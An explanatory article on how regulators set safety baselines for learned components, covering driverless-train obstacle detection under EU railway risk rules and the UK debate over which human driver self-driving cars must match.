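# Safety Baselines for AI Components: Showing That a Learned System Is at Least as Safe as What It Replaces

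## What a safety baseline is and why learned components need one

A safety baseline is the level of safety against which engineers and regulators judge a new component or system. It often comes from current practice, so the new component or system must be at least as safe as the person or machine it replaces. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

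Driverless trains on open main lines are a good example. Metros have physical barriers to keep people and objects off the track, but on a main line the driver watches for them, so without a driver something else must watch the track. The French rail safety authority, EPSF, works through a simplified replacement in its note *Artificial intelligence* (2023). A camera films the track ahead, and a trained neural network sorts the images into six categories: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, animal, tree or rock, and carries on as before if there is no obstacle. If there is smoke, it speeds up to the permitted maximum, because a fire beside the line could spread to a train stopped next to it.

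An authority must now decide how good this network has to be. EPSF points out that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because some errors make no difference. If the network mistakes a rock for a tree, the train still brakes. The errors that matter involve a clear track or smoke. A false "clear" can cause a collision, and an error about smoke can send the train at full speed towards a person or stop it beside a fire.

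Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, assume that no vision system will detect every obstacle in an unpredictable environment. The approval authority must therefore accept imperfect performance above some minimum, and it needs a target to test against.

### Hazard, risk and dangerous failure

European railways take their definitions of hazard, risk and safety from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, which sets out a common method for assessing risk. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, such as an undetected person on the track whom a train could hit. Risk is the frequency of accidents and incidents that cause harm, together with the severity of that harm. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe system may still carry some risk, and the definition doesn't specify how much.

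The dangerous failure rate is the number of times per hour of operation that a component fails in a way that creates a hazard. A detector that stops the train for a shadow has failed, but usually not dangerously. The Regulation calls a failure "improbable" at no more than 10⁻⁷ per operating hour and "highly improbable" at no more than 10⁻⁹. EPSF explains that both rates are design targets for electronic systems. The stricter one applies where a failure could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths, and the looser one applies where the likely toll is very small but includes at least one death. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running.

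A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rigorously engineers must build a safety function and how often it may fail dangerously. The worse the consequences of failure, the higher the grade. Aviation and the car industry use similar scales under other names.

Developers combine all this in a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence plus a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. For the train, the claim might be that the risk of striking a person is acceptably low on a named line, in daylight and below a certain speed, so the argument would not cover running at night.

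### How conventional safety software gains acceptance

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a working group with members from Airbus, the French railway SNCF, Thales and other firms described established safety practice before asking whether machine learning could fit into it. Engineers first work out what would happen if each function of the whole system failed, and the severity of the consequences determines the integrity level. They then write requirements, refine them level by level until a programmer can turn them into code, and verify the result against the requirements. On the railways, an independent assessor reviews the work.

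Safety standards treat hardware and software differently. Electronic parts break at random, and reliability handbooks give their failure rates, so engineers can calculate a rate for the assembled equipment from its parts list. Software does not wear out. It fails because of a fault in the specification, design or code, and the failure recurs whenever the same inputs do. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The standards set stricter development rules for higher integrity levels, which should let fewer faults through, and regulators accept whatever risk the remaining faults pose.

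Engineers assign a failure rate to the system, but for the software they rely on having followed the prescribed process. They do not run the software for a billion hours and count failures, an approach Delseny and colleagues call intractable in practice for estimating the probability of such rare events. Instead, they infer a low failure rate from a good process. As far as Delseny and colleagues know, classical safety assessment does not quantify the uncertainty in its own results. Practitioners compensate with deliberately pessimistic assumptions and with revisions after accidents.

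The inference is reasonable if the specification is sound. According to EPSF, the output will match expectations if the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. Everything the engineers do after writing the specification checks that the product conforms to it.

### Why this breaks for a learned component

Nobody can write a complete rule for what counts as an obstacle. Delseny and colleagues illustrate the problem with "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but "person" leads to "human", and each new term needs its own definition. They concede that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. The weakness matters most when the concept in the specification is far removed from the data the system receives, and a camera supplies only pixel values, more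 than six million of them in a single high-definition frame. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) notes that a train's detector must also associate an obstacle with the train's own track. The same person may be an obstacle to a train on one track but not to a train on the next.

Without such a rule, developers use labelled images in place of a detailed specification, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset has to count as part of the specification. It is an awkward specification, though, because training can also introduce behaviour that nobody intended, and a reviewer cannot look through a hundred thousand photographs and confirm that they completely define an obstacle.

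A learned component can also be wrong when nothing has broken. Even with sound hardware and code that runs exactly as written, the network may still classify a track as clear when a person is on it. EPSF traces such errors to three causes. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true boundary between, say, "clear" and "not clear". The training data may lack some situations that occur on the line. Or training may settle on parameter values that are better than nearby values but not the best the model could reach. None of these is a coding mistake, so reviewing the code will not reveal them. Car makers had already met a similar problem with driver-assistance equipment whose limitations could endanger people without any failure, and they wrote a separate standard for it, ISO/PAS 21448, on the safety of the intended function.

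Specialists disagree about how to classify these errors. Delseny and colleagues argue that machine learning is subject to both random and systematic error, so software standards, which cover only systematic error, do not apply in their current form. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, instead describe new sources of systematic failure. Both descriptions are partly right. A network with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, which makes each error systematic. But engineers cannot list in advance the images that cause errors. At most, they can measure how frequently such images occur in service.

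How often a learned component fails depends on where the train runs. A network trained on summer images may do worse in snow, even if its code is unchanged. Performance can also decline over the years as sensors age, a windscreen with a different tint is fitted in front of the camera, or new signal gantries appear that are unlike those in the training images, according to EPSF. A training set that represents the line faithfully would help, but Delseny and colleagues note that nobody can prove a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. For images of an open environment, engineers can detect some cases of poor representation but cannot guarantee that the training set is representative.

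The German project safe.trAIn tested how far careful engineering can close these gaps. Its partners built an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train, working from a list of known weaknesses of machine learning. Zeller and Schnitzer, both of Siemens, report that suitable methods existed for many of these weaknesses, including mislabelled data and lack of robustness. The project could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real images, or with unreliability in rare and difficult situations. The second problem is serious for an obstacle detector because people are rarely on the track. The project also did not address the network's uncertainty or apply the available methods for detecting drift in the data once the train is in service.

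The thresholds were also difficult to set. The safe.trAIn method calls for one on each measure, but it may be impossible to determine clearly how a given weakness affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to use their judgement. Published standards give little help. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50126 do not yet address machine learning, and the railway software standard EN 50716 discusses it only abstractly, in an annex. The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes a development process for AI but does not specify the safety requirements the resulting system must meet.

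In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a paper on automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning is less to blame for these difficulties than engineers often assume. Much of the difficulty comes from the open environment, where developers cannot foresee every situation. The paper attributes a narrower set of problems to learned models: the properties of the training data, the opacity of networks with enormous numbers of parameters, and the way a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output. A rule-based obstacle detector would face the same open environment and also lack a complete specification, so the old method would not work for it either. Conventional railway software mostly avoided the problem because it handled tasks such as signalling and speed control and left the open track to the driver.

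### What a comparison supplies

Without a complete specification, engineers need another way to tell whether a component is good enough. Delseny and colleagues compare the risk from a model's errors with the risk the system can accept. If the errors add far more risk than is acceptable, careful development of the component is not enough, and an independent safeguard must catch them. If the two risks are about the same, engineers must control the errors together with ordinary development faults. If the risk from errors is far smaller, existing standards are sufficient. Engineers cannot tell which case applies until someone has decided what risk is acceptable.

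The safety of present practice can serve as a baseline. Train drivers sometimes fail to see things in time, and society accepts this. European railway law recognises comparison with an existing system as one of several routes to approval, and Tagiew and Balaji consider human performance a legitimate source of targets for machine vision. Long before approval, a target also lets developers work out how large their training and test datasets must be, and so roughly what the project will cost.

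Comparing a network with a driver also avoids part of the problem of defining an obstacle. Testers can show both the same scenes and record which of them reacts, and how soon. Part of the difficulty remains, however, because someone still has to decide which scenes to sample.

Any comparison of this kind involves five steps:

1. Choose the reference. "The train driver" could mean the average driver or an alert one on a good day, and the two set different targets.
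2. Measure it. Drivers have no data sheet, and serious errors are too rare to observe easily.
3. Translate the result to the component. An accident record reflects the driver, the brakes, the signalling and the behaviour of people near the line. The network takes over only the watching.
4. Match the conditions. Both sets of figures must come from the same operating domain, meaning the tracks, speeds, weather and light for which the authority is to approve the system.
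5. Test the difference. With limited data a worse system can look better by luck, so the authority has to settle how much evidence it wants and whether it will tolerate any shortfall.

Delseny and colleagues summarise a short example from an annex to ISO/PAS 21448 about an automatic emergency brake for cars. The reference is traffic without the brake, and engineers use field data to estimate the probability of a rear-end collision in that traffic. The hazardous event they are testing for must be less probable than such a collision. They use this maximum probability to estimate how many kilometres of driving data they need at each speed limit, and they may repeat the process until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

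## Three sources for the baseline: a standard, an existing system or a numerical target

European Commission Regulation 402/2013 sets out three "risk acceptance principles" that a company can use to show that a railway risk is acceptable. The company can follow a code of practice, compare its system with a reference system, or estimate the risk and check it against an explicit target. The baseline therefore comes from a written standard, the record of an existing system, or a numerical target.

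The procedure applies to changes that are significant for safety. If no national rule determines whether a change is significant, the company making it, which the Regulation calls the proposer, decides using six factors: the worst credible result of a failure, novelty, complexity, how hard the change is to monitor, how hard it is to undo, and how much has already changed through smaller steps. Replacing a driver with a camera and a neural network is plainly significant. The proposer then defines the system, lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard and applies one or more of the principles to each. The measures that make a risk acceptable become safety requirements, and an independent assessment body checks the process and the result.

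One train can use all three routes. For example, the brakes may follow a standard while the obstacle detector needs a separate risk analysis. The proposer chooses which principle to apply, and the assessment body may not impose a different one, although it can find that the proposer applied the chosen principle badly. The European Commission notes in the recitals that companies have used all three successfully and that explicit risk estimation is common for complex or innovative changes.

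In the EPSF example, a train hits a person because the network classified the track as clear. This section follows that hazard through each route.

### Codes of practice

A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls one or more hazards when a company applies it correctly. To count under the Regulation, it must be relevant to the hazard, available to assessors and widely recognised in the railway industry. A proposer can use a code from outside the industry, but must justify it to the assessment body. If a suitable code covers a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. A proposer who departs from the code must show that the alternative is at least as safe.

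Rules already exist for some hazards of driverless trains. ATO-Risk, a German research project on acceptable risk for automated trains, planned to use these rules where they existed, for example for equipment that checks whether a level crossing is clear. No such rule covers a camera watching the open line. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Safe.trAIn*, found no concrete standards or established development processes for AI-based perception on driverless trains.

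The software standard EN 50716 lists machine learning as "not recommended" at all four safety integrity levels, as Röhrig (2025) notes in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*. Röhrig works for TÜV Rheinland, the testing company that examined the safe.trAIn project's example safety case. A company may still use machine learning, but it must justify doing so for its specific application. It must also account for any other requirements of the standard that a learned component cannot meet, including required activities and documents.

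Röhrig suggests borrowing from other standards, including the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800. A railway company would have to apply that document by analogy and show, case by case, that its measures are effective enough for the required integrity level, because there is no ready-made set of measures for each level.

Car makers have three main documents to work with, and a learned component falls partly under each.

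- **ISO 26262** deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is in the relevant situation, and by how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. The ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. For random hardware failures at level D, the standard gives a target below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and it also lets manufacturers derive a target from field data on a similar, trusted design. Software gets prescribed methods and no failure rate. A neural network that misses a pedestrian while running on sound hardware falls outside the standard, because nothing has malfunctioned.

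- **ISO 21448** covers that missed pedestrian. This is the full standard, published in 2022, that replaced the earlier ISO/PAS 21448. Developers look for limitations in the function and for conditions that expose them, such as low sun behind a person in pale clothes. They then improve the function or restrict where it operates, test the dangerous scenarios they know about and search for ones they don't. They stop when the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. The developer has to set and justify that criterion, and the standard offers several possible grounds for it, including comparison with existing systems.

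- **ISO/PAS 8800** adds requirements for the AI itself. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, specify and check the datasets, analyse the causes of errors, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. They also monitor the component after release.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the acceptance level to the vehicle developer because a general standard on AI cannot sensibly set one number for every use. The same pedestrian detector could serve a parking aid at walking pace or an emergency brake at motorway speed, and it might work alone or alongside a radar. A miss rate that is tolerable in one of these vehicles would be dangerous in another, so the developer must take the number from another source.

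ISO and IEC have also begun work on a general standard for AI in safety functions. In January 2024 they published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which describes methods but contains no binding requirements. They then started on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, so a railway proposer who relied on it might still have to persuade the assessor that the industry recognises it.

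Codes of practice do not provide a baseline for the obstacle detector. The railway's own software standard recommends against the technology, and the borrowed standards describe how to develop and check the detector but set no limit on how often it may miss a person.

### Reference systems

A proposer can also point to a similar system whose safety people already accept. Medical regulators in the United States use a comparable idea when they clear a device as substantially equivalent to one legally on the market. In the railway Regulation, a reference system must meet four conditions:

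1. Experience in use has shown that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
3. It operates under similar operational conditions.
4. It operates under similar environmental conditions.

The existing system must be one that would still qualify today, so a company cannot choose an obsolete one that authorities tolerate only because it is already in use.

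If a reference system meets all four conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable. The proposer can take safety requirements for the new system from the reference system's safety analyses or accident record. If the new system deviates from the reference system, the proposer must show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference system, a code of practice or explicit risk estimation. If the proposer cannot show this, it must use a code of practice or explicit risk estimation to find additional safety measures for the deviations.

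The text is less clear about a candidate that meets only some of the conditions. On a strict reading, it is not a reference system, because the Regulation requires it to satisfy "at least" all four. The proposer then needs a criterion from somewhere else. On a more generous reading, the missing similarity is a deviation that needs extra proof, and the old system's safety level remains the target. Both readings lead to further analysis.

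Most driverless metros, the obvious technical candidate, are unsuitable because they have no equipment that does the job of the main-line detector. The ATO-Risk researchers thought urban systems could serve as references only in exceptional cases. Röhrig knows of no obstacle detection system that fully takes over this task from the driver. The driver is therefore the only candidate that does the same job on the same line.

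### Whether a train driver can be a reference system

Tagiew and Balaji, of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, argue that a driver can be a reference system and that this simplifies approval. They rely on the word "similar" in the Regulation. A machine needs to reproduce only the functions it takes over from the driver. A developer would list the driver's functions, identify how the technical system performs each one, and compare the driver and the system function by function.

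Tagiew and Balaji consider the output interfaces obviously similar, since the driver and the machine both act on the train's controls. For the inputs, which are harder to compare, they report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye, in which case a fairly simple performance comparison would be enough. The consensus comes from a German specification, DIN SPEC 91516, that was still unpublished when they wrote, so it is weak support for a legal argument.

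A detector that uses laser or radar has input less similar to the driver's. Tagiew and Balaji treat this as a deviation, so the developer must show by another route that the detector is at least as safe as the driver. This is a generous reading of the Regulation. A strict assessor could answer that there is no reference system unless the interfaces are similar. That would be odd, because adding a radar could make the train safer but rule out the simpler route to approval.

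The operating and environmental conditions limit which evidence a developer can use. Published studies of drivers come from several countries, which Tagiew and Balaji warn may be a problem under the Regulation. Drivers' performance on a Japanese line is not automatically a valid baseline for a German one.

The ATO-Risk researchers, whose project was commissioned by the same centre, started from a different position. In 2021 they expected many hazards of driverless operation to need explicit risk analysis, because neither codes of practice nor reference systems existed for them. They did accept partly automated trains as a reference. Software drives these trains between stations while a driver stays in the cab. Several were already in service, and the researchers wanted to assess them, with particular attention to human reliability, so that they could check that targets for driverless trains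 did not lower the present level of safety.

The two positions overlap. Tagiew and Balaji cite ATO-Risk's 2023 final report in support of treating the driver as a reference system, and both sides want to know how reliable drivers are. But for Tagiew and Balaji, matching the driver can itself make the risk acceptable, whereas in the original ATO-Risk plan, a separate analysis sets the target and the comparison with today's trains is a check on it.

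On the wording alone, Tagiew and Balaji have the better case, because the Regulation's definitions do not exclude the driver from a reference system. The Regulation explicitly excludes human operators from a "technical system", but a reference system need only be a "system", which covers any part of the railway undergoing a technical, operational or organisational change. The required system description also includes human elements where relevant.

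The condition about acceptable safety is harder to meet. A driver on a fast train often cannot stop within the distance he can see, and the railway manages that risk with fences, crossings and laws against trespass. Society has accepted the safety of this whole arrangement but has not separately accepted the driver's ability to spot a person on the track. That acceptance therefore extends to a neural network that matches the driver's eyesight only if the rest of the arrangement stays the same.

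The driver's other duties can also be overlooked. ATO-Risk found that a few existing risk analyses count railway staff as a safeguard against failures elsewhere. Removing the driver removes that safeguard, so those analyses remain valid only if the new automation also provides the safeguard, which may have nothing to do with seeing obstacles.

The reference-system route could therefore work for a camera-based detector on a similar line, one function at a time. It does not work if the developer lacks a reliable measurement of the driver's performance or adds sensors that an assessor considers dissimilar.

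### Explicit risk estimation

If neither a code of practice nor a reference system covers a hazard, the proposer must estimate the risk explicitly, in numbers, words or both. The criterion for accepting the risk must come from EU legislation or notified national rules. For failures of electronic equipment, one of the Regulation's two design targets applies, depending on the most credible unsafe consequence of the failure.

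Missing a person would usually cause one death, so the looser target of 10⁻⁷ per operating hour would apply. The target would be 10⁻⁹ for a lorry or a landslide, because missing one could derail a full train. If the same network is used to detect all of them, the stricter target applies to at least part of its function. The proposer may use a less demanding rate if other barriers, such as fencing, give the same level of safety.

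The rates are the strictest targets an authority can demand if other member states are to recognise the approval, though a country may set stricter ones through a national rule to maintain its existing safety level. A proposer may use a looser target for a specific hazard if it shows that the existing safety level will not fall. Current practice therefore affects the result even on the route that does not require a reference system.

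Besides meeting the target rate, the proposer must control systematic faults through processes that match the target and are defined in acknowledged standards. For the obstacle detector's software, the acknowledged standard is EN 50716, which recommends against machine learning, so a numerical target alone does not avoid the gap in the codes of practice.

The ATO-Risk researchers chose a scoring method from a German standard because Germany lacked the data to reliably estimate the many parameters of a fully quantitative analysis. The analyst selects an accident category, gives credit for any barriers, and reads off a tolerable hazard rate. The scores correspond to the level of safety accepted on German main lines today. The target is the same for a relay circuit and a neural network, although the choice of technology affects the evidence.

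Röhrig and Walter (2025), in the summary sheet to the same *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, report that the safe.trAIn detector performed too poorly in tests for its intended use. It therefore failed before these questions could decide the outcome. They add that the safety evidence relied heavily on testing, and that tests could represent real operation only to a limited extent. Better test results would not have solved this second problem.

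### GAMAB, minimum endogenous mortality and ALARP

Railway engineers have three well-known rules for deciding how much risk a whole system may pose. They came from different countries, and an older edition of the railway standard EN 50126 described all three.

GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, is the French rule that a new transport system must be, overall, at least as good as a comparable existing one. It applies the reference-system comparison to total risk, so a driverless train could detect obstacles less well than a driver and still pass if it prevented enough accidents caused by speeding or missed signals. The Regulation ties acceptance more closely to the particular hazards the reference system covers.

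Minimum endogenous mortality, from Germany, starts with the risk of death that people face from technology in general, including work, sport and transport but not illness. This risk is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, and the rule takes it as 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new system should not noticeably increase it. The rule assumes that one person may be exposed to as many as 20 technical systems, so each gets a twentieth of the total:

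2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains, that is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The starting figure is old. In many rich countries, the death rate from all causes for children of that age is now below 2 × 10⁻⁴, so current data would give a tighter limit. The figure of 20 systems is an assumption, and doubling it would halve the limit.

Britain's rule requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as generally intolerable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Meeting a numerical target in that range is not enough,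 because a cheap improvement might still be available.

An invented example shows how the rules can lead to different conclusions. A driverless regional train would replace a conventional one on a line that 250,000 people use or cross. Accidents on the existing line cause an average of 0.4 deaths a year, and analysts expect 0.5 with the new train. The most exposed person would face a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per year. A second sensor would cost €400,000 a year and prevent 0.2 deaths a year, or €2 million for each death prevented. The authority values preventing a death at €3 million.

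| Rule | Comparison | Verdict on the design |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | 0.5 deaths a year against 0.4 | Reject |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 8 × 10⁻⁶ against a limit of 10⁻⁵ | Accept |
| ALARP | Risk in the middle range; the sensor costs less than the value of its benefit | Accept only with the second sensor |

With the sensor, expected deaths fall to 0.3 a year and the train passes all three tests. But the results can also change without any change to the train. If the old line had caused 0.6 deaths a year, the original design would have passed GAMAB. If the sensor had cost €40 million a year, or €200 million per death prevented, ALARP would probably not have required it. Only minimum endogenous mortality depends on neither the old railway nor the cost of improvement, so a design that makes this line more dangerous passes it.

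### Aviation's equivalent level of safety

Aviation combines written rules with comparison. An aircraft must normally meet detailed airworthiness requirements, but American and European authorities can still approve a design that does not meet one of them if compensating features provide an "equivalent level of safety". The baseline is the safety that the written requirement would have achieved. The railway rule for departing from a code of practice works similarly.

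This helps only if there is a requirement to compare the learned component with. An engineer who replaces one kind of warning system with another can ask what protection the original rule provided. But when a network replaces a pilot's judgement, the relevant rules may cover the pilot's training and licence and contain no performance figure for the software to match.

Large aircraft also have an explicit risk target. A failure condition that could cause a catastrophic accident must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause such a condition. Regulators started with the historical rate of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, giving 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic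 failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ for each.

Aviation's numerical target began as a comparison with earlier aircraft, though engineers now use it without consulting those aircraft's accident records. For software, aviation regulators rely on the development process, as railway regulators do.

### Weaknesses of each source

A standard may not cover the relevant hazard, or may prescribe a process for it without setting a performance level. A weak code can be especially harmful under the Regulation, because accepting it ends the analysis of that risk. If an assessor accepted a code that required careful image labelling but set no limit on missed people, the proposer could satisfy it with a poor detector. The requirement that a code be relevant to controlling the hazard guards against this, but only if the assessor notices the difference between following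 a good process and achieving a safe result.

An existing system may have a poor safety record that people tolerate because nobody has found an affordable way to remove the danger. Once such a way exists, that record becomes a bad target. The existing system may also differ from its replacement in ways that an average conceals. For example, a driver may react late because he is tired, while a network may react instantly to most people but repeatedly fail to recognise one type of clothing, or change its behaviour after a software update. The driver's record doesn't show how acceptable these new hazards are, and the Regulation extends acceptance only to hazards the reference system covers.

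An explicit risk target avoids both problems but may be impossible to verify. The Regulation requires estimates to be robust, meaning that minor changes in the assumptions do not produce significantly different requirements. In railway risk analysis, however, uncertainty in only a few parameters can shift the result by more than a factor of ten, which is enough to change the safety integrity level.

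Direct testing is no easier. To show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about three billion hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take 600 years to accumulate them. For the looser target of 10⁻⁷, the same fleet would need six years, during which neither the network nor the conditions on the line could change. The authority has to decide before the trains enter service.

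## Which human driver should a self-driving car be compared with?

Railways select and train professional drivers, whereas a self-driving car can replace anyone with a licence, including people who drive drunk, exhausted or while reading a phone. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active, may therefore be safer than one reference driver and more dangerous than another.

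In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published twenty guidelines on automated driving. Under guideline 2, an authority may approve a system only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission called a "positive balance of risks". The commission did not specify whose driving it meant. The natural comparison is total harm on the roads, which would make all drivers the reference. But the same guideline puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations, which fits better with a stricter reference.

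The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, consulted on this choice. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists their three options. A self-driving car could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about anything more specific. The Commissions' joint report of January 2022 recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. Industry has since added a fourth candidate, an ideal driver who is never inattentive.

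### A child runs out from behind a van

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on a residential street with a 30 mph limit, 15 metres in front of a car. The distance the car needs to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time before the brakes take effect, and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car, here 7 metres per second every second. The speeds and reaction times below are illustrative.

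| Who is driving | Speed | Reaction time | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted person | 30 mph | 2.0 s | 39.7 m | Hits the child at 30 mph |
| Attentive person | 30 mph | 1.0 s | 26.3 m | Hits the child at 28 mph |
| Attentive person who slowed down for the van | 20 mph | 1.0 s | 14.7 m | Stops just short |
| ADS | 30 mph | 0.3 s | 16.9 m | Hits the child at 11 mph |

The ADS reacts faster than any of the human drivers, but it hits a child whom a more cautious driver would have avoided. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which driver the ADS is compared with.

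### The average driver

A system is safer than the average driver if it causes less total harm than the whole population of drivers would over the same miles, so no single crash can make it fail this test. A regulator using this reference would add the child's injury to the fleet's total harm and compare that total with the human one. The crash might even count in the system's favor, since many people driving down that street at 30 mph would have hit the child harder.

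The argument for comparing self-driving cars with the average driver is that the average reflects how much harm driving causes. If self-driving cars replace a cross-section of ordinary driving, harm falls as soon as they are safer than average, and a regulator who waits for something better leaves people exposed to the old risk. The British government cites American crash data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, as evidence that one fleet is already safer than the average driver.

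The trouble is that a small number of very dangerous drivers can make the average much worse than typical driving. Suppose attentive, sober drivers have one crash per million miles, while impaired or distracted drivers, who cover a tenth of all miles, have ten. The average is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes per million miles

An ADS that crashes 1.5 times per million miles has a crash rate about 21 per cent below the average for human drivers, but 50 per cent above the rate for the attentive drivers who cover most of the miles. An attentive driver who switched to it would therefore be more likely to crash.

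The average also varies with time and place. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, warned in its feedback on draft rules that decades-old national data could set a weak target for a service such as automated valet parking. It wanted developers to use recent data for the same area and service, and to aim for better safety than those data show.

### A driver who causes no at-fault crash

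The fault-based option allows an ADS to be involved in a crash as long as it is not to blame. Being hit from behind at a red light doesn't count against it, but running the light and hitting someone does.

This is a very demanding standard for a fleet. A person can drive for decades without an at-fault crash, partly through luck. A large fleet can cover more miles in a week than a person does in a lifetime, so even an excellent system will eventually cause a crash. Taken literally, the standard allows no at-fault crashes. A regulator could instead tolerate a very low rate, but would then have to choose that rate.

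Blame is also an incomplete guide to safety. A car that brakes abruptly for shadows may cause rear-end collisions, and the drivers behind may take most of the blame for following too closely. In the case of the child, the ADS was within the speed limit and reacted almost at once, so some courts might find no fault. Others might decide that 30 mph was too fast beside a van that blocked the view, but they would then already be comparing the ADS with a careful driver.

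### The competent and careful driver

British law already judges people against this driver. A motorist commits careless driving if their driving falls below what the law expects of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous driving if it falls far below. The UK government's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) calls the standard the legal benchmark for deciding whether a person is driving safely. British documents sometimes say "careful and competent" instead, with the same meaning.

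The competent and careful driver is skilled, attentive and sober, and therefore safer than the average driver. The standard excuses crashes that such a driver could not have prevented, however bad the outcome, but does not excuse a crash merely because it is common among ordinary drivers.

Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to go slowly on residential streets with parked cars and to look out for children running out between them. A competent and careful driver would therefore probably have slowed before the child appeared, and the ADS that continued at 30 mph would fail. But the result depends on how much the reference driver slows. A driver who slows to 20 mph stops in time, but one who slows only to 25 mph, with the same one-second reaction time, hits the child at about 19 mph, which is worse than the ADS's 11 mph impact. Neither the statute nor the Highway Code specifies what speed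 a careful driver would choose beside this van.

### The driver who is never inattentive

In 2022 Waymo introduced a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver is never drunk or tired and never looks away at the wrong moment. No real person can drive like this for a lifetime, so NIEON seems to be the strictest of the four references.

Comparing an automated driving system (ADS) with an ideal driver is stricter about attention, but not necessarily about caution. Suppose a child appears from behind a van when both are travelling at 30 mph. The ideal driver, with a one-second reaction time, hits the child at 28 mph. The ADS hits the child at 11 mph, so it passes the test easily. But the test does not assess the decision to drive past the van at 30 mph, because that decision came before the test began. To assess it, the tester must also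 examine how the car approaches places where someone might appear.

The British government notes that one operator uses an ideal driver as its baseline, who may resemble a competent and careful driver under some definitions. The resemblance is close if "careful" means alert, but weaker if it also means anticipating dangers that nobody can see yet.

### Equivalent to, or higher than?

In August 2022, the British government chose the competent and careful driver as the standard. *UK government issues response to Law Commissions' report on self-driving vehicles* (2022), from the lawyers' society SCL, reports the government's reasoning that the law already holds people to this standard, so it should hold machines to an equivalent level of safety. In the government's consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard, 5 per cent were neutral and 39 per cent did not support it. According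 to the government, none of the opponents considered it too strict.

The House of Commons Transport Committee called the standard "too weak and too vague" and wanted a clearer, more demanding threshold. The government refused, as the trade publication Highways News reported in *Government rejects claims driverless safety rules are "too weak and too vague"*.

Parliament then allowed for either level. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles aimed at two results. Authorised vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers or safer (the Act says "equivalent to, or higher than"), and British roads should be safer than they would have been without the vehicles.

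A fleet could meet one aim and miss the other. Injuries could rise even if every self-driving car were as safe per mile as a careful driver, because cheap rides could draw many passengers from buses and add a lot of traffic. Conversely, a fleet that mainly replaced drunk drivers could reduce injuries while driving less safely than a careful person.

On 17 June 2026, the government published a draft statement that would set the minimum safety standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. Lightwood (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the consultation would remain open until September. The government does not appear to have published its response yet, so the standard is still a proposal.

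Those who wanted a higher standard argued that careful and competent driving is undemanding even for people, and unambitious for machines with faster reactions and better sensors. Some expected a stricter standard to save more lives, and others thought a weak one could reduce public acceptance. A study by the consultancy DG Cities gave some support to the argument about acceptance, finding that safety above the level of careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public backing.

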